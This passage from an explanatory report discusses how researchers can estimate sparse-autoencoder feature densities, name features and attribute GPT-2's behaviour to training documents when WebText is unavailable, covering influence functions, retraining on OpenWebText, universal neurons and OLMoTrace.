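If a word appears in 45 documents of the sample, the estimate for WebText is 45 / 0.03 = 1,500 documents, with a 95% range of about 1,100 to 2,000. If the same word appears in 2,600 OpenWebText documents, the difference is too large to be sampling error alone. The researcher should report both figures but rely on the estimate from the sample, unless the word tends to come late in long pages.

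When a study needs the frequency of every token, as Stolfo and colleagues' method does, no single source is good enough for the whole vocabulary. The researcher can run the analysis three times, using frequencies from the sample, from all of OpenWebText and from an unrelated web corpus, and should state how it treats tokens with a count of zero. If the same neurons stand out each time, the result probably doesn't depend on the missing corpus. If different neurons stand out, the researcher can leave out the rarest tokens and check whether the results then agree.

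## How often would a feature inside GPT-2 have been active during training?

Researchers could estimate how often many features would have been active during training by running GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder over the WebText test sample. They usually look up densities measured on OpenWebText instead, which for some features could differ from the WebText estimates by a factor of two. The size of the autoencoder and the length of the passages can change the estimates much more than the choice of corpus does.

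### What density measures

The density of feature i on a corpus D is the expected share of D's tokens on which the feature's activation is above zero:

ρᵢ(D) = P(fᵢ(x) > 0), for a random token from D

Here x is GPT-2's list of 768 numbers at that token, and fᵢ is the autoencoder's entry for the feature. The density therefore depends on the model, the autoencoder and the corpus.

Outsiders have only GPT-2's finished weights, so they cannot measure how active a feature was during training. They can only ask on what share of tokens the feature would be active if the finished GPT-2 processed all of WebText. That share, the feature's density on WebText, indicates how much relevant text there was to learn from.

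An invented example shows how much the corpus can matter. Suppose a feature is active on 20% of tokens in toxic documents and 0.1% of tokens elsewhere. If all documents are equally long and a share t of them are toxic, then

ρ = 0.20t + 0.001(1 − t)

The feature's density is 0.52% with OpenWebText's toxic share of 2.1%, and 0.96% with WebText's 4.3%. A researcher who relied on OpenWebText would estimate that about 47 million WebText tokens activate the feature, when the true number was 86 million.

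The gap depends on how specific the feature is. If it were never active outside toxic documents, its density would differ by the full ratio of 4.3 to 2.1. If it were also active on 1% of tokens in other documents, the densities would be 1.82% and 1.40%, the first 30% higher than the second. The density of a feature for commas would hardly differ.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that toxic documents are as long as other documents. If WebText's toxic documents were half as long as its other documents, they would contain only 2.2% of its tokens, and the feature's density would be 0.54%, almost the same as in OpenWebText. The 20% figure also might not hold in both corpora. If many of WebText's toxic documents are spam, a feature that responds to insults in ordinary prose may be less active in them.

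### How the corpus shapes the autoencoder

The corpus also helps determine which features an autoencoder has in the first place. Training minimizes an average over the tokens of a corpus, so it favors directions that are useful often. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI define a feature's importance as its expected squared activation, which is roughly how much worse the reconstruction would be without it. This can be split into two factors:

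importance = density × (average squared activation when active)

If a direction is twice as common in OpenWebText as in WebText, and equally strong in both, it matters twice as much in training an autoencoder on OpenWebText as in training one on WebText. The autoencoder trained on OpenWebText is therefore more likely to use one of its limited number of features for that direction.

An autoencoder may have no feature for a very rare direction. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, and their training method adjusts dead features to capture some of the remaining error. Something that occurs once in 10 million tokens would occur about 900 times in WebText, and GPT-2 would have processed it about 11,000 times in 12 passes. GPT-2 could well have learned to represent it, even if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

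### Which text the public autoencoders used

Joseph Bloom released the best-documented set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small in February 2024. Bloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes 12 autoencoders with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText. Those tokens are about 3% of the corpus.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also used 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features.

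The training data for OpenAI's autoencoders is harder to trace. The notes to *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, released in December 2023, report about 64 million training tokens but don't name the corpus. These autoencoders read from the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. Gao and colleagues released a second set in June 2024, and their paper doesn't name the corpus either.

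Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists OpenWebText as the dataset for one of the June 2024 autoencoders. But the configuration it uses comes from a copy of the files that Bloom had reformatted, so the label may be an assumption made during the conversion. Neuronpedia has no training configuration for the December 2023 release.

OpenAI could have trained its autoencoders on WebText itself. It has the corpus, and Alec Radford, who led the GPT-2 paper, is also an author of the autoencoder paper. Gao and colleagues trained some autoencoders for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, but both WebText and OpenWebText contain at least that many, so the amount of data doesn't show which one they used. The 6.4 billion tokens are exactly 100 million passages of 64 tokens, so the number was probably chosen for convenience.

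Outsiders may be able to find out whether OpenAI trained its autoencoders on WebText or OpenWebText. OpenAI published a viewer that shows passages on which each feature is active, and a researcher could search OpenWebText for a few hundred of these passages. If nearly all of them appear word for word, they probably came from OpenWebText. If only a third or a half do, WebText is a plausible source, since at least 29% of its documents are also in OpenWebText. This would identify where the displayed passages came from, which is probably but not necessarily the corpus used for training. If the autoencoders were trained on WebText, they may be the only public ones trained on GPT-2's own training corpus.

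Autoencoders have also been trained on the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports interpretable features in every layer and autoencoders that often recovered more than 80% of the loss. The corpus used to train these autoencoders is unconfirmed, so anyone comparing their feature densities with Bloom's would need to check it first.

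| Autoencoders | Part of GPT-2 small | Training text | Passage length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Feed-forward part of each layer | About 64 million tokens, corpus not named | Not reported |
| Bloom, February 2024 | Input to each layer | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | 128 tokens |
| Kissane and colleagues, 2024 | Attention output of each layer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | Mostly layer 8 | Not named in the paper; OpenWebText according to Neuronpedia | 64 tokens |
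| Leask and colleagues, 2025 | Layer 8 | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | Up to 128 tokens |

People are still adding to this collection. Neuronpedia's list of GPT-2 small releases includes two from November 2026, one of them for the model's individual neurons.

### What Neuronpedia's densities are based on

One of Bloom's features on Neuronpedia is labeled "references to website domains" and has a density of 0.021%. Neuronpedia took its example passages from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, all from OpenWebText. If the density comes from the same prompts, the feature was active on about 660 of the 3.1 million tokens.

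That is enough for a reasonable estimate of the feature's density on OpenWebText, but 3.1 million tokens is a small sample for rarer features. If a feature is active on none of them, the researcher can be 95% confident that its density is below about one in a million, assuming its activations are independent. A feature just below that limit could still be active on about 9,000 tokens of WebText. Over 12 passes, GPT-2 would have processed those tokens more than 100,000 times in total. A note on Neuronpedia that a feature has no known activations therefore doesn't mean it had no role in training.

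### Autoencoder size and passage length

In Leask and colleagues' eight autoencoders, density depends heavily on the number of features. An autoencoder's average feature density is the average number of features active on a token divided by the total number of features. In the smallest autoencoder, about 35 of 768 features are active on a token, for an average density of 4.6%. In the largest, about 44 of 98,304 are active, for an average of 0.045%. The averages differ by a factor of about 100, although the model, layer and corpus are the same.

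A larger autoencoder can have narrower features. For example, it may have separate features for years, months and days of the week where a smaller one has a single feature for dates. Each of these is active less often than the single date feature, even though dates are just as common in the text. A feature's low density is therefore not enough to show that its subject was rare in training.

Gao and colleagues' main design fixes the average density in advance. It keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 32 and 32,768 features, the average density is about 0.1% on any corpus, so changing the corpus can make some features more common only by making others less common. Whether a feature counts as active also depends on the other features, since a moderately strong feature can be set to zero because 32 others are stronger on that token.

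Passage length also affects density. GPT-2 trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used passages of 64. They found that the two densest features in their GPT-2 small autoencoders at layer 8 were always related to position. One was more active later in the passage and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other was more active earlier and was active on about 35%. These figures may not hold for passages 16 times as long.

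The third-densest feature marks the first token of a passage, but counting every activation above zero gives it a density of about 30%. The first token makes up only 1.6% of a 64-token passage, and would make up just 0.1% of a 1,024-token one. The other 95% of the feature's activations are much weaker and fall on later tokens. Gao and colleagues found these uninterpretable and suspect they are interference. Reporting a second density that counts only strong activations, such as those above a tenth of the maximum, would show when weak activations account for most of a feature's density.

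Running an existing autoencoder on longer passages is not a good solution. Researchers found that Bloom's autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activity well in the first 128 tokens of a passage but much less well after that. Beyond that point, a change in a feature's density might come from the autoencoder's errors rather than from a change in GPT-2. Measuring density over the full 1,024-token passages GPT-2 was trained on would require an autoencoder trained on passages of that length.

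### How the corpus affects a feature's name

Researchers usually name a feature by reading its top-activating examples, the passages in a corpus on which it is most active. If the corpus contains little of the text that activates the feature most strongly, they may choose the wrong name.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much such names depend on the corpus. They ran BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words, on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They looked at the ten sentences from each source that most strongly activated a given neuron, a single number in BERT's final layer.

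On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia text, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Across the four sources, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Annotators also looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activity. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore not good evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the pattern.

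The team's explanation is that each source covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, and BERT represents each source's sentences in a separate region. The sentences furthest along any direction then tend to come from one small part of that region, where sentences resemble each other. Another source's sentences are in a different region, so its top sentences have something else in common.

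This problem is probably smaller for researchers who substitute OpenWebText for WebText. Both corpora cover a broad range of web pages and share many documents, whereas Quora questions and novels have little in common. Sparse autoencoder features are also meant to be more specific than neurons. But the experiment suggests that it is risky to name a GPT-2 feature using a narrow source, such as Wikipedia or a benchmark, and assume the name describes how GPT-2 used the feature on WebText.

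Top examples can mislead even when they come from the right corpus. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it activates on every "stop" can score well on a test that mostly rewards covering the feature's activations and gives little weight to false alarms. They also found a feature in GPT-2 small that activates most strongly on repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, but its ordinary activations mostly seemed unrelated to repetition.

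Even a sensible name describes a feature more accurately in some corpora than in others. In the invented example, 81% of the feature's activations in OpenWebText are in toxic documents, compared with 90% in WebText. The feature behaves the same way in both corpora, but "toxic text" describes it better in WebText because WebText contains more of it. A researcher can get a more balanced picture by reading passages from several corpora and including random activations as well as the strongest ones.

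### Experiments with different training text

Kissane and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on the wrong text can lack a needed feature. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), they studied the "refusal direction" in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. This is a direction in the model's activity associated with declining requests. An autoencoder trained on The Pile could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. Its closest feature was too broad and was less effective than the original direction at controlling whether the model refused.

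An autoencoder trained on chat data did better on both counts. The report is preliminary and covers one direction in one model. GPT-2 had no chat training, and general web text differs from chat much more than OpenWebText differs from WebText. The result is more relevant to researchers who use an autoencoder trained on OpenWebText to study GPT-2 on specialized text.

Features may not transfer well between datasets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether features in Google's Gemma 2 could identify answerable questions. Features that worked on one set of questions did not work consistently on others.

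Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that autoencoders learn spurious features from text unlike a model's training data. In *FaithfulSAE*, they therefore trained autoencoders on text that the models, including GPT-2 small, had generated themselves. They prompted GPT-2 small with only a start-of-text marker and collected about 111 million tokens.

GPT-2's own output is an appealing substitute for its missing training data because the model learned to imitate WebText. If the imitation were perfect, every feature would have the same density on generated text as on WebText. GPT-2 small is far from perfect, but a researcher could easily test how close it comes by comparing each feature's density on the samples OpenAI released from GPT-2 small with its density on the WebText test sample.

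Cho and colleagues measured how stable the features were. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text with different random starting values, matched their features one to one, and counted a feature as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

| Training text | Features shared, GPT-2 small |
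|---|---|
| The Pile | 54.1% |
| GPT-2 small's own text | 52.6% |
| FineWeb | 52.1% |

These figures come from one pair of autoencoders per corpus, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The choice of text mattered more in Pythia 2.8B, a larger model. Its autoencoders shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text, about 22% on two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% on a third. This suggests that unusual text can make features less stable, while the choice between general web corpora makes little difference for GPT-2 small.

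The team also counted "fake features", defined as those active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training on a model's own text reduced their share in five of seven models, including GPT-2 small, but not in the two Pythia models. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because The Pile, one of the alternative datasets, was Pythia's training corpus. If they are right, generated text is a useful substitute when the training data is missing, but no better than the training data itself.

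The table doesn't show whether autoencoders trained on different corpora learn the same features, because each pair used the same corpus. To test that, researchers would need to match the features of an autoencoder trained on OpenWebText with those of one trained on The Pile, then compare the overlap with that between two autoencoders trained on OpenWebText. Cho and colleagues' settings include OpenWebText, and they have published their autoencoders, so other researchers may be able to run this test without training new ones.

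The comparison within one corpus is essential because random starting values alone make a large difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between different starting values. Without that baseline, a researcher who changed the corpus and found 30% overlap might wrongly blame the corpus for the other 70%. They also found that autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per token, like Cho's, were less stable than the older kind that penalizes activity, like Bloom's.

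### Measuring density on WebText

None of these experiments compares WebText with OpenWebText. A researcher can use the WebText test sample to compare feature density in the two datasets. The researcher would divide the sample's documents into passages of 128 tokens, run GPT-2 small and one of Bloom's autoencoders on them, and count the tokens on which each feature is active. Doing the same with OpenWebText documents, cut to 1,024 tokens, would show which features differ most in density.

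Activations cluster in particular documents, so the margin of error should be based on documents instead of tokens. If document j has Tⱼ tokens and the feature is active on aⱼ of them, the estimated density and its standard error are

ρ = Σaⱼ / ΣTⱼ

SE ≈ √(Σ(aⱼ − ρTⱼ)²) / ΣTⱼ

In the invented example, the density of 0.96% would have a standard error of about 0.008 percentage points. This is more than ten times the error from treating every token as independent, but still small enough to distinguish 0.96% from OpenWebText's 0.52%. For a feature active in only a handful of the sample's documents, the estimate would at best give the order of magnitude of the density.

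The estimate applies to text that GPT-2 did not train on. For most features this should make little difference, since GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data. But a feature that responds to a passage GPT-2 memorized from one training document could be strongly active on that document and inactive throughout the sample.

### When WebText is the wrong corpus

For many purposes, the best corpus is the kind of text the model is being used on now. A researcher who wants to know which features are active when GPT-2 processes legal contracts should measure feature density on legal contracts. They could not learn this from the density on WebText, even if OpenAI released the corpus. Kissane and colleagues similarly argue for training autoencoders on the relevant kind of text, because many interesting tasks are in specific areas such as chatbots or biology.

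Researchers can also study a feature's effects without the training data. For example, to find out whether a feature makes GPT-2 more likely to predict a closing quotation mark, they can switch it off in passages with open quotations and see how the predictions change.

But this argument doesn't extend to claims about how the feature formed. Suppose a feature for chess moves is active on one token in 50,000 in a collection of recent news articles. A researcher can report that the feature is rare in those articles. To claim that GPT-2 was rarely trained on chess moves, the researcher would need an estimate for WebText, which may have had more pages from chess forums. Estimates based on another corpus can be badly wrong. For example, the unknown-word marker is common in some benchmarks but was rare in WebText.

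Knowing a feature's exact density on WebText would not be enough to explain why GPT-2 learned it. One of two equally common patterns may help far more in predicting the next token, and training would favor that one. Researchers can test such explanations by training their own models without some of the documents that contain a pattern and checking whether the feature still forms.

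## Can GPT-2's behaviour be traced to particular training documents?

Nobody outside OpenAI can trace GPT-2's behaviour to particular training documents, because every method of doing so needs the documents. Researchers can instead score OpenWebText documents using GPT-2's weights, train a new model on OpenWebText and study that, or study a different model whose training data is public. The results may suggest what kinds of text shaped GPT-2, but they can't show that a given page did.

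### Retraining without a document

Data attribution means estimating how much each training document contributed to something a model does. The ideal experiment is to train the model again without one document, keep everything else the same, and measure what changes:

effect of z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

Here z is the document and f is a number that describes the behaviour. Most studies set f to the model's loss on a passage called the query. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows f to be any measure that varies smoothly with the model's weights, such as the activity of a feature.

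Measuring each document's effect on GPT-2 by retraining the model without it would take about 8 million retrainings. Most of the results would be impossible to interpret, because removing one document would usually change the model less than starting from different random weights does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this randomness is a problem even when researchers use retraining only to check a method that needs less compute.

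Removing a document may change nothing if the training data contains a duplicate, because the model still learns from the other copy. If two newspapers ran the same story, each copy can have a measured effect near zero, even if the model learned some fact from that story alone. Methods based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deal with this by averaging a document's effect over many subsets of the training data, including subsets without the other copy, but they need even more retraining.

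### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document without any retraining. It starts from the assumption that training has brought the average loss to a minimum. If one document counted slightly less, the minimum would move slightly, and calculus can predict where it would go. The score of document z for query q is

influence(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

- g_z is the gradient of the loss on document z, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
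- g_q is the same list for the query. The ᵀ means that the two sides are multiplied entry by entry and added up.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the minimum, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place and a single document can hardly move them.

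If the model trained on n documents, removing document z should raise the loss on query q by about influence(z, q) / n. A positive score means the document helped the model predict the query. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

Suppose a tiny model predicts only the word after "Hong". It has one parameter, s, and gives "Kong" the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Each of its 100 training documents contains "Hong" once. The next word is "Kong" in 90 of them and some other word in the other 10. The average loss is lowest when p is 0.9. The query is a new passage that contains "Hong Kong".

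At p = 0.9, the gradient is p − 1 = −0.1 for a document with "Kong" and p = 0.9 for a document with another word. The query's gradient is also −0.1, and H is p(1 − p) = 0.09. A document with "Kong" therefore scores (−0.1 × −0.1) / 0.09 = 0.11, and a document with another word scores (−0.1 × 0.9) / 0.09 = −1.

| Document removed | Score | Predicted change in the query's loss | Change after retraining |
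|---|---|---|---|
| One with "Kong" | 0.11 | +0.00111 | +0.00112 |
| One with another word | −1 | −0.01000 | −0.01005 |

The predictions are within about 1% of the truth. Such predictions are harder to make for large language models. GPT-2's training did not reach a minimum, since even the largest model still underfitted WebText. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For GPT-2 small, it would have 124 million rows and columns, or about 15 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part of the Hessian separately from much smaller matrices.

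Other methods use information from throughout the training run. TracIn, for example, compares a document's gradient with the query's at each checkpoint and adds up the results. OpenAI released almost nothing that such methods need for GPT-2. Pythia, a family of models trained on The Pile, is much better documented.

| Requirement | Methods that need it | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | All | Six short passages in the GPT-2 paper | Public |
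| Final weights | Influence functions | Public | Public |
| Checkpoints | TracIn and similar methods | Not released | 154 per model |
| Order of the documents | Exact retraining, and attribution to a stage of training | Not released | Public |

### Scoring OpenWebText with GPT-2's weights

Since GPT-2's weights are public, a researcher can apply the influence formula to any document. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 XL with documents from OpenWebText, using LoGra, their method for reducing the computation that influence functions need.

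A layer's gradient for a document is a sum, over the document's tokens, of products between the layer's inputs and the error signals that training sends back to it. LoGra compresses the inputs and error signals before multiplying them, which avoids computing the full gradient. In the large experiments, this left 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per layer. LoGra saves these numbers for every document and searches them for each new query. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, this search ran about 6,500 times as fast as with EK-FAC.

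The team scored a random billion-token subset of OpenWebText, about 11% of the corpus. Storage space was the main limit on its size. They write that they "anticipate" a large overlap between OpenWebText and GPT-2 XL's training data, because both corpora were built the same way, but they did not test this. At least 29% of WebText's documents are known to be in OpenWebText. If the overlap is no higher than that, the subset contained only about 3% of GPT-2's training documents. Even if the two corpora were identical, the document with the most influence on a given output would have been missing from the subset about nine times out of ten.

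Choe and colleagues judged the GPT-2 XL results by reading examples. They gave the model the start of a sentence, let it continue, and looked at the documents that scored highest for the continuation. When GPT-2 XL wrote about measuring inflation, the top documents were about wages, consumer prices and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. When it compared dogs with cats, the top documents described the temperaments of dogs, Bengal cats and Siamese cats.

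These documents are on the same subject as the output, but they don't explain its more peculiar parts. For example, GPT-2 XL wrote that the Bureau calculates the consumer price index by dividing by total employment, which is wrong. None of the excerpts in the paper contains this error, so a researcher could learn from them that the answer resembles other writing about inflation, but not where the error came from.

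In one case, the top documents had no apparent connection to the model's output. GPT-2 XL had answered a question about whether humans can fall in love with robots, and the documents were about campaign finance, a Wikipedia committee and a company with a six-hour working day. Choe and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for such failures. The model's output may be too incoherent to have a meaningful gradient, the subset may contain nothing similar, or the gradients may reflect properties of text that people don't notice. With the real training documents, researchers could at least rule out the second reason.

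Raw influence scores often favoured outliers with very large gradients, so the team also normalized the scores by adjusting each one for the document's influence on itself. This gives more readable results, but the top document is no longer necessarily the one whose removal would change the output most.

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra's accuracy separately on smaller problems, including GPT-2 trained on WikiText, where they knew the training data and retraining was practical. In one test, they removed the training passages with the highest scores for a query, retrained the model and measured how much worse it predicted the query. In another, they drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each, and checked whether adding up the scores of the passages in each half correctly ranked the resulting models. Across their experiments, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC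 and clearly better than the other methods they tried. This is good evidence that LoGra works on documents a model has trained on, but it doesn't validate the GPT-2 XL results, where many of the documents may never have been in the training data.

In the "Hong Kong" example, suppose someone finds a 101st document that contains "Hong Kong", which the model has never processed. Its gradient is −0.1, so its score is 0.11, the same as that of each of the 90 "Kong" documents the model learned from, even though the new document contributed nothing to the model's behaviour. The scores match because the formula uses only the document's text and the model's weights, not whether the document was in the training data. The score estimates how much the query's loss would rise if someone removed one of the original 90 from the training data, or how much it would fall if someone added the new document.

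*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that have most influenced a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

Some of the OpenWebText documents that Choe and colleagues scored were surely in WebText, and for those the scores estimate a real influence on GPT-2. But a researcher can't tell from the scores which documents those are, and can conclude at most that text like the high-scoring documents pushes GPT-2 toward the behaviour. If the top hundred documents for some output were all press releases, for example, it would be reasonable to suspect that press releases in WebText had taught GPT-2 to produce it, and to check how common they are in the WebText test sample.

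The test sample could also serve as a control, because GPT-2 did not train on it. A researcher could score its documents against a set of queries, then do the same for an equal number of OpenWebText documents of similar length. If the best matches from the test sample scored as high as the best from OpenWebText, a high score would not be evidence that a document was a source of GPT-2's behaviour.

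It isn't clear that gradient methods are better than ordinary keyword search at finding the source of an output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, did better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Part of the difficulty is that influential documents don't have to look relevant. In earlier research on how models learn facts, the documents that most influenced a model's answer often did not state the fact.

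### Can the weights reveal the documents?

In principle, researchers might avoid needing a replica by working backwards from GPT-2's weights to its training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried this for fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a small dataset. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It searches a pool of public text for documents whose combined gradients best match the change in weights.

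In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to sort news articles into four categories. Their method then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which had been in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model supplied a category for each passage.

| Text used to train a new classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen at random | 65.6% |
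| 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen by the method | 80.1% |
| The real news articles | 88.3% |

The pool didn't contain the real articles, so the method found useful substitutes for the training data. The chosen passages were only slightly more like the articles than random ones were, scoring 1.07 against 1.11 on a measure of distance between collections of text. In a separate test, a selection made up entirely of real training examples scored 0.685.

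Morris and colleagues also mixed the real fine-tuning data into the pool. The results improved as its share grew, and they suggest that an attacker may be able to locate real training data this way. But they report only the accuracy of the new classifier and the similarity of the text, not how many of the real documents the method picked out. Both measures could improve simply because a richer pool makes every choice better. They describe what the method finds as text that "may or may not be the exact training data".

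Nobody can currently apply this method to WebText, because it needs the weights from before training and OpenAI has not published GPT-2's initial random weights. The fine-tuning datasets were also less than a ten-thousandth the size of WebText, with 10,000 examples of at most 64 tokens each. A search of this kind can only return pages that are in the pool, so it would never find a WebText page that has since disappeared from the web.

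### Training a new model on OpenWebText

A researcher who trains a model on OpenWebText has all the training documents and can remove or rewrite any of them. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, did this to study how a model learns an exception to a grammar rule. Most English verbs that take an object can be made passive, but a few can't. For example, "The meeting lasted one hour" is a normal sentence, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. Few people are told this, so they must learn it indirectly from the language around them.

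The two linguists trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture on a 100-million-word subset of OpenWebText, each with a different random seed. They compared the models with human volunteers on 140 pairs of active and passive sentences. For verbs of duration such as "last", people rated the passive sentence 62 points lower than the active one on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 points for verbs such as "push". Across the 28 verbs, the models' preferences correlated with people's at 0.91. A model based on three-word sequences reached 0.68, so the transformers had learned more than which short phrases are rare.

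Leong and Linzen then tested two explanations by changing the training text and training new models. One is that a learner notices that a verb is common in active sentences but almost never passive. To test this, they made passive uses much rarer for a verb that normally has them. The other is that the passive suits verbs whose object is affected by the action, as a cup is when someone drops it. To test this, they gave a verb without a passive the kinds of subject and object that usually appear with a verb that has one. In a final experiment, they added an invented verb and varied how often it appeared and which words it appeared with.

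Frequency and meaning each contributed independently to the difference between the two kinds of verb, and neither explained all of it. This is causal evidence of a kind nobody has for GPT-2, though it traces the behaviour to types of sentence rather than individual documents. Because Leong and Linzen had the training data, they could also search it for their test sentences, and they found one of them, "The journey lasted three days", word for word.

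The same two linguists had found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-2 also has preferences about passives that resemble people's. It probably acquired them in much the same way as the new models, because the relevant evidence is spread over very many ordinary sentences that any large collection of English would include. The new models also scored only slightly below OpenAI's GPT-2 on a general test of grammar, although they were trained on about an eightieth of the data. The argument would be much weaker for something GPT-2 could have learned from a handful of pages, such as a minor politician's date of birth. OpenWebText may not include those pages, and even if it does, a new model may learn the fact from a different page than GPT-2 did.

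Conclusions about a model's internal parts are harder to transfer between models than conclusions about its behaviour. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five replicas each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The replicas of each size were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers ran all the models on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that were active on the same tokens in every model.

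For each neuron in one model, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. Some correlation will arise by chance when there are tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

| Model | Universal neurons |
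|---|---|
| GPT-2 small replica | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium replica | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M | 1.26% |

If a researcher trained a new GPT-2 small on OpenWebText and worked out which documents had produced a particular neuron, OpenAI's model would most likely have no matching neuron. This would be true even if OpenWebText were a perfect copy of WebText, because a different random seed is enough to cause the mismatch.

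The percentages depend on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. Matching single neurons is also a strict test, because it can miss a property of the text that both models represent but spread over different neurons. The neurons that did recur were often easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, some to a comma just before the current token, and one made the model less likely to predict a year.

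These would be the best candidates for attribution in a new model if OpenAI's GPT-2 small has them too. A researcher could check this by running GPT-2 small on the same 100 million tokens as the five replicas and repeating the comparison. Retrained models also come with checkpoints. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five retrained models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints.

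### Studying a model with public training data

GPT-2 is a poor choice for many questions about how training data shapes a model. The Allen Institute for AI has published the complete training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for passages that match a model's output word for word. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens.

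The tool can find a phrase quickly, without reading the whole corpus, because it sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. If the full phrase doesn't occur, the tool checks the entries on either side of where it would be to find how much of the phrase's beginning does occur. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation.

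Anyone could build the same kind of index for OpenWebText and search it for phrases from GPT-2's output, but the results would not show for certain whether a phrase was in WebText. With OLMo, if a phrase is missing from the index, the model did not copy it from its training data.

This lets researchers measure how much of an answer is copied, and which part. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied this approach to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself.

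Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret matching documents as having had a causal effect on the output. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of pages, or might have written it without the matching documents. The tool also misses sources that differ slightly from the output. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it did well at tracing very short pieces of computer code after their variables were renamed, but did badly on pieces longer than 15 tokens because each new name interrupts the match.

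With checkpoints and a known data order, researchers can also ask when a document mattered. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied 18 training runs of Pythia and its variants. They measured how far each step moved the model toward its final weights:

contribution = ‖θ* − θ_before‖² − ‖θ* − θ_after‖²

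Here θ* is the final weights, and θ_before and θ_after are the weights before and after the step. They estimated each document's contribution to this from the checkpoints. To test the estimates, they reran three stretches of the smallest model's training and saved the weights at every step, so that they could calculate the exact values. The correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

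Literary text was relatively prominent among the larger contributions early in training, and scientific and technical text became more prominent later. In the model Nishida and colleagues examined most closely, hardly any documents pushed the weights away from their final values in the first half of training, but 8% to 10% did near the end. They acknowledge that a smaller distance to the final weights doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. But if GPT-2 went through a similar shift, its final weights alone would not reveal it.

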